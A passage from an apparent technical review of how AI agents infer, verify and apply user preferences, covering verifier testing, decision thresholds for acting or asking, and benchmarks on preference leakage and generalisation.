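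In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the overall score was 64.0 with a limit of five revisions and 61.8 with a limit of ten. The lower score is consistent with extra revisions letting in more bad hypotheses, but doesn't prove it. With a limit of five, only 5% to 16% of sessions ended without an accepted hypothesis, so the extra revisions could directly affect only those sessions. It may be that no number of revisions would have helped them, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Checking by hand the hypotheses that the verifier accepted only after the fifth revision could show whether more of them were bad.

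### How to test a verifier directly

A more direct test is to plant hypotheses whose quality is already known. The tester takes records for which the right answer is clear, writes several hypotheses for each and gives them to the verifier one at a time in random order. For the user who chose a compact car, a cheap restaurant and a free attraction, these could be:

| Planted hypothesis | Type | Correct verdict |
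|---|---|---|
| Prefers budget options when travelling | Good | Accept |
| Prefers compact cars | Over-specific | Reject |
| Wants the cheapest of everything in life | Over-broad | Reject |
| Is a student | Unsupported | Reject |
| Likes some options more than others | Nearly empty | Reject |
| Prefers luxury when travelling | Contradictory | Reject |

The tester then counts false acceptances separately for each type of error, because an average would not show that a verifier catches every contradiction but misses every over-broad hypothesis. The test set should also include records where a gift or a lack of alternatives explains the choices, and records that support no preference. Some of the bad hypotheses should come from the loop's own generator, because a verifier may find a similar model's mistakes harder to spot than ones the tester wrote.

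Small tests give only rough estimates of a verifier's reliability. If a verifier accepts 10 of 100 bad hypotheses, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate runs from about 6% to 17%. If it accepts 2 of 20, the interval runs from about 3% to 30%, so a test with 20 hypotheses of each type can reveal only large differences between the types.

Once the tester knows both error rates, the verifier's acceptance rate becomes informative. Jain and colleagues use the relation

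$$P(\text{accept}) = g\,a + (1-g)\,f$$

to estimate how much of a model's output is really valid. PREFINE's verifier accepts about 74% of first proposals in later sessions. If it accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, then 80% of those proposals are good. If it accepts 39% of bad ones, only about 69% are. The error rates may change between sessions, so the planted hypotheses should cover both short and long records.

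### Another judge or better evidence

Using a separate model as the verifier is the easiest remedy. It should help when the generator has a habit that the verifier doesn't share. It is less likely to fix agreement bias, which Andrade and colleagues also found when the verifier and the agent came from different model families. Adding more judges helps only a little. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 14 models rejected 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four models voted against it raised this to 30.9% and still kept 95.5% of the valid feedback.

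Asking the same model more often or in more detail also brings modest gains. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of attempts at computing tasks, where one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. It gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.4% with sixteen. Combining scores on three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion. Comparing two rival hypotheses in this way would at least stop a verifier from approving everything, although one of the rivals would still need to be "no preference". The verifier should also judge each pair in both orders, because in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

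Testing a hypothesis on observations held back from the record is a stronger check, because the user's own choice decides whether a prediction was right. Suppose each decision has four options, and a correct hypothesis predicts the user's choice 80% of the time while a useless one does so 25% of the time. If the agent requires at least two correct predictions out of three, it will accept the useless hypothesis 16% of the time and reject the correct one 10% of the time. Requiring at least four out of six reduces false acceptances to 4% but leaves false rejections at 10%. To catch over-specific hypotheses, however, the agent should hold back a whole kind of decision, such as all the restaurant choices. For a user with only three recorded choices, that leaves two to learn from and one to test on.

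Forecasting the user's next choice avoids this sacrifice. The agent writes down its prediction before the user chooses, so the model can't adjust its reading of the hypothesis to fit the result. Because that choice may be months away, the agent could use a model's verdict to decide whether to store a hypothesis provisionally, then keep or discard it based on how accurate later forecasts are.

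## What is the trade-off between generalising too much and too little?

A verifier that requires more evidence keeps more bad hypotheses out of memory, but also more good ones. For example, an agent can test whether a hypothesis predicts choices held back from the record. Suppose again that a correct hypothesis predicts each choice with probability 0.8 and a useless one with probability 0.25. With six choices held back, the error rates depend on how many correct predictions the agent requires.

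| Correct predictions required | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 17% | 2% |
| 4 of 6 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 of 6 | 0.5% | 34% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.02% | 74% |

Better evidence would reduce both errors, but a stricter pass mark reduces one and increases the other. The best row depends on how much harm each error would do in the decision the agent has to make.

### When to act on an uncertain preference

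Suppose the agent believes in a preference with probability $p$. Acting on it brings a benefit $B$ if the preference is right and a cost $C$ if it is wrong, and holding back brings neither. Acting is worthwhile if the expected gain is positive:

$$pB - (1-p)C > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

After the compact car, the cheap restaurant and the free attraction, the probability of "prefers budget options" was 0.66. Suppose the user asks for a film, and the agent considers listing a free one first. A good suggestion gains 1, and a bad one loses only 0.5 because the user can ignore it. The threshold for acting is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, so the agent should go ahead. Booking a non-refundable economy ticket may also gain 1 if it is right, but lose 4 if it is wrong. That raises the threshold to 0.8, which is above 0.66, so the agent should ask before booking.

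Strictly, $p$ should be the probability that the action suits the user, because even thrifty people sometimes pay more. For the economy ticket, that probability was 0.62 in the earlier calculation, which leads to the same decision.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) argue in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that missing a preference only makes an answer less helpful, while using one in the wrong place can expose sensitive content to people the user never meant to see it. This is a good reason to set a high threshold for using a preference in an email to a colleague. But failing to act can be the worse error. If the record suggests that the user may be allergic to nuts, avoiding nuts might bring a benefit of 20 if the suspicion is right and a loss of 1 if it is wrong. The threshold is then 1/21, so the agent should avoid nuts even if the probability of an allergy is only 5%.

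The rule also assumes that the agent can hold back without any loss. If a booking form requires a fare class, the agent has to guess unless it can ask. When all wrong guesses are equally bad, $B$ and $C$ don't affect the choice, and the agent should pick the most probable class.

Asking has a cost too. Let $q$ be the cost of interrupting the user, and assume that the user answers correctly. The agent acts after a "yes" and holds back after a "no", so asking has an expected gain of $pB - q$. This is better than acting straight away if $q < (1-p)C$, and better than holding back if $q < pB$. The agent should therefore ask when

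$$\frac{q}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{q}{C}.$$

If asking a question loses 0.2, this range is 0.2 to 0.6 for the film and 0.2 to 0.95 for the ticket. At a probability of 0.66, the agent suggests the film and asks about the ticket. It should still ask about the ticket at 0.9, even though that is above the original threshold of 0.8, because a 10% chance of losing 4 is an expected loss of 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 lost by asking.

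### One pass mark for many decisions

A verifier usually checks a preference when the agent saves it to memory, before anyone knows whether it will affect a film list or a plane ticket. Suppose half of the hypotheses the verifier tests are good, and the agent acts once on each one the verifier accepts. For film suggestions, requiring three correct predictions out of six gives the highest average gain, 0.45 per hypothesis tested. For plane tickets, requiring four is best and gives 0.38, while requiring three gives only 0.15. If a mistake carries a penalty of 40, the agent gains on average only if the verifier requires five or six. But requiring five would reduce the gain from film suggestions to 0.33.

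An agent can avoid this compromise by storing a tentative hypothesis with its confidence, for example "probably prefers budget options (about 0.66, from one car, one restaurant and one attraction)". It can then require a different level of confidence for each decision. The verifier only has to reject hypotheses that are too improbable or too vague to be useful for any decision, and the agent can update the confidence after a new observation without reversing an earlier decision to accept or reject the hypothesis.

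The agent's confidence in a preference should match how often such preferences are right. A developer can check this by collecting preferences that the agent stored at about 0.7 and testing whether about seven in ten are right. The agent also has to use the number, and a model may not do so reliably if the number only appears in its prompt. It may be safer for ordinary code to compare the confidence with the threshold.

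Even for a single purpose, the best threshold can depend on the model. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tuned PROSE, the best threshold ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 across four models. It didn't simply rise with ability, since GPT-4o had the highest general knowledge score of the four but a middling threshold of 0.5. The thresholds may differ because some models give higher scores than others for the same evidence. A developer who changes the model should set the threshold again.

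The exact values deserve little weight. Removing the check altogether lowered the average quality of the texts only from 1.07 to 1.02, on a scale from −2 to 2, with standard errors of about 0.05, so the choice of threshold probably made little difference either. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that the components the check removes hardly affect their measure, because these components rarely contradict the user's true preferences and often have no effect on the text. A false preference could do much more harm if the agent were booking flights.

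### Preferences that models fail to extend

Generalising too little is easy to overlook because users don't see the better answer they could have had. *Towards Natural Personalization* measured this problem with 100 fictional users. GPT-4.1 wrote ten preferences for each user and three more that a reader could infer from them. For example, someone who prefers home-cooked food, hiking and cruelty-free cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products.

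In the test of generalisation, the users revealed their original preferences gradually. For example, one user planned to try a gym, later said she couldn't stick to it, and then enjoyed a dance class. Unrelated conversations brought the history to about 37,000 tokens. The model then answered an open question about one of the additional preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. Its grades correlated at 0.88 with a person's grades on 100 answers.

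Models did worse on the additional preferences than on the original ones. A reminder to use the user's preferences eliminated this gap for Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, but not for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

However, the reminder is worded as if a preference applies. One did apply to every question in the benchmark, so the results can't show how often the reminder would make a model bring up a preference where it doesn't belong.

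Some of the low scores may also reflect reasonable caution. In one published example, a user likes street food, quirky hotels and experimental make-up, and the benchmark's inferred preference is that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters. The benchmark's rules allow inferences only between neighbouring domains, but street food and films seem further apart than that. Plenty of people who enjoy unusual food also watch blockbusters.

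The researchers checked the inferences by hand, in a test similar to a multiple-choice question about which answer fits the original preferences. But a model can often find the right answer from the options alone. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 56% of the time without seeing any conversation, compared with 25% for guessing.

The grading also favours answers that commit to a preference. To get top marks, an answer has to centre on the preference throughout. An answer that only asks for more information gets 2 out of 5 for quality, even if asking was sensible. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model uses preferences, but not that it leaves them out when it should.

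### Sound preferences in the wrong place

A preference can be true, well supported and properly worded, and still be wrong for a particular request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that retrieves the preference may recommend fast tracks. A verifier would have been right to accept the preference when the agent stored it, because the mistake arises only when the agent applies it to the request for sleep music.

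Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, RPEval, to test whether models recognise such cases. Each basic item pairs a request with one preference, and the model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. The final test set has 953 items. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for each type.

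| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models did badly at ignoring preferences that didn't apply, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each one did. When there were several preferences, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%. In written answers, the models rarely left out a relevant preference. They much more often built the whole answer around a single preference or added unnecessary suggestions based on it.

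Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table supports this only for the three larger models, because the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score.

Feng and colleagues' benchmark also counts some answers as errors that *Towards Natural Personalization* would reward. Suppose a user prefers guesthouses to hotels and asks where to stay. If an answer suggests both, *Towards Natural Personalization* gives it only 3 out of 5 for agreement with the preference. If an answer suggests only guesthouses, Feng and colleagues would call it a "filter bubble" when general suggestions were also appropriate. Tuning an agent on one of these benchmarks could therefore make it worse on the other.

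Agents can also bring irrelevant preferences into answers to requests that have nothing to do with the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Without a memory, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving personal details out of its answers to such unrelated questions. Its score fell to 77.6 with a memory that retrieves similar passages, and to 38.0 with MemU, which summarises what it has learned about the user.

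A model without a memory has no personal details to insert, so a near-perfect score is expected. The difference between the two memory systems is more informative. Hu and colleagues found that systems that summarise users or describe their character generally led to more inappropriate personalisation than simple retrieval. Any agent that turns observations into general statements may run the same risk, because a general statement can seem relevant to far more requests than a single past booking can.

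Across all the models and memories tested, the overall score was 26% to 61% lower than for the same model without memory. That score covers repetitive answers and excessive agreement with the user as well as the use of irrelevant preferences. One cause of the drop was that the memory systems returned entries even when none was closely related to the question. The models also gave these entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

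### Models that judge well and answer badly

Newer models often recognise that a preference is out of place but use it anyway. Jang and colleagues showed this with RPEval and *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model applies suitable preferences and suppresses unsuitable ones. It has 10 user profiles, each with 39 situations. On average, 1.7 of a user's preferences suit a situation and 3.3 don't. For example, a taste for jokes and emojis would suit a message to a friend but not a letter to the tax office.

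In BenchPreS, Gemma-4-31B correctly suppressed 99% of the unsuitable preferences when Jang and colleagues asked it only whether each preference should apply. But when they asked it to write the answer, the same preferences appeared almost everywhere. GPT-5.4, as the judge, rated this leakage 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

On the RPEval items with stated preferences, the four models correctly suppressed 74% to 81% of irrelevant preferences when they only had to judge, compared with the 6% to 38% that Feng and colleagues found. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Jang and colleagues used newer models and an English translation, and merged "support" and "dominate" into one label. But their results suggest the earlier figures are too pessimistic for current models that only have to judge.

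When models had to label each preference and write the answer in the same reply, their labels usually got worse. Ministral-3-8B suppressed 84% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write the answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, failures came mainly from answers that followed wrong labels, and less often from answers that ignored correct ones. Reasoning before answering didn't solve this, and more reasoning left GPT-OSS-20B's leakage essentially unchanged.

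To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying a preference:

$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress}).$$

They read this score when the model chose its label, so the answer could not affect it. Telling the model to write an answer afterwards raised the score by 0.3 to 5.2 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Telling it to write "Task completed." instead raised the score by at most 0.2 and often lowered it. The instruction to answer made the models more willing to apply both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but they still ranked suitable ones above unsuitable ones about as well as before.

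This is like lowering the threshold for acting without changing the evidence. Under the threshold rule, an agent acts when the odds $p/(1-p)$ exceed $C/B$. For Qwen3.5-27B on BenchPreS, the score rose by 1.26, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. If we treat the score as the agent's belief, the effect is the same as dividing $C$, the harm from a mistake, by about 3.5. The threshold for the non-refundable ticket would fall from 0.8 to 0.53, and an agent with a belief of 0.66 would book it without asking.

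Jang and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift by estimating its average size on a fifth of the cases and subtracting that from the score before the model chose a label. Ministral-3-8B then suppressed 71% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS, up from 15%. But on RPEval's stated preferences, leakage in the answers fell only slightly for three models (from 5.37 to 4.94 in one case) and stayed the same for Gemma. The correction also requires labelled examples and the model's probabilities, which developers who use a model over the internet may not have.

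### Limiting, checking, asking and abstaining

If the agent knows in advance where a preference applies, it can avoid generalising too much by writing that scope into the hypothesis. *RLVF* (2024), a study of learning from verbal feedback, gives the example of a user who specifies that a rule applies only to emails to their boss. When the agent infers a preference, it has to guess the scope, and can guess too narrowly. The hypothesis "prefers budget options when travelling alone" would stop the agent from choosing a tiny car for the family holiday, but it would also stop the agent from looking for a cheap family hotel that the user might have liked.

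Recording the situations in which a preference was observed is safer than treating them as its firm limits. "Prefers budget options (seen only on solo trips)" leaves open whether the preference extends to family trips, and an agent can still use it for later low-stakes decisions. But no description can list every exception. A preference for rhythmic music, for example, would need exceptions for sleeping, studying, funerals and many other occasions.

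Storing a scope with each belief seems to have the weakest evidence of the four remedies. HabitusMem does this, but a direct test would have to compare the same agent and preferences with and without the scope. In the scripted sessions by Liang and colleagues, agents sometimes read a wider rule into a note that still stated the preference's limits, which is a reason for doubt.

A second check at the time of use can take the new request into account, which an earlier check cannot. Jang and colleagues also tested it more directly, by having each model judge the preferences in a separate call and then giving it those judgements when it wrote the answer. The table shows averages over four models, on the judge's scale from 1 to 10. Fulfilment measures how well the answers followed the preferences that did apply. The cases behind the two sets of figures may differ slightly.

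| Test | Leakage, answering directly | Leakage, separate check | Fulfilment, answering directly | Fulfilment, separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | 9.3 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| RPEval, stated preferences | 8.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| RPEval, preferences implied in conversation | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The check reduced leakage without making the models ignore suitable preferences. But it helped least with preferences the model had to infer from earlier conversations, which are closest to the ones an agent infers from behaviour.

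Other checks at the time of use had a clearer drawback. Hu and colleagues compared five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. Three improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20%, but lowered the score on LoCoMo, a test of remembering long conversations, by up to 8.5%. The other two left LoCoMo scores stable and improved OP-Bench by at most 6.7%. The lower LoCoMo scores show that a filter can remove information the agent needs, but LoCoMo mainly tests memory for facts, so they aren't direct evidence that the agents generalised preferences too little.

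RP-Reasoner, the method Feng and colleagues propose, decides whether a preference applies by considering why the user phrased the request that way. If $q$ is now the request, $m$ the memory and $i$ a possible intention, the method is based on

$$P(i \mid m, q) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m).$$

Suppose the memory alone gives a probability of 0.8 that the user wants rhythmic music and 0.2 that they want quiet music. Someone who wants quiet music might ask for help with sleeping 30% of the time, and someone who wants rhythmic music only 1% of the time. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.06 for quiet music and 0.008 for rhythmic music, so the request raises the probability of quiet music to 88%. The remembered preference is still accurate, but the request outweighs it. Feng and colleagues report that RP-Reasoner improved decision accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set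 of known failures from a commercial assistant.

Asking is the best option when a mistake would have serious consequences and the user can easily answer. CLIPR's results show that questions can help an agent learn rules, but the results are weaker evidence about when to ask whether a stored preference applies to the current request. If the agent includes a proposal in such a question, the user can reply with one word, as in "The economy ticket can't be refunded. Shall I book it?"

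Abstaining means leaving the preference out of the current decision, though the agent can keep the hypothesis. The benchmark by Yoon and colleagues partly tests this with requests where the agent should leave an argument blank. An agent that always abstained would never misapply a preference, but it would be useless as a personal assistant. Abstaining makes most sense when the probability is low or the user is about to choose anyway. If the agent lets the user choose the fare class, it also gains an observation that no stored preference has influenced.
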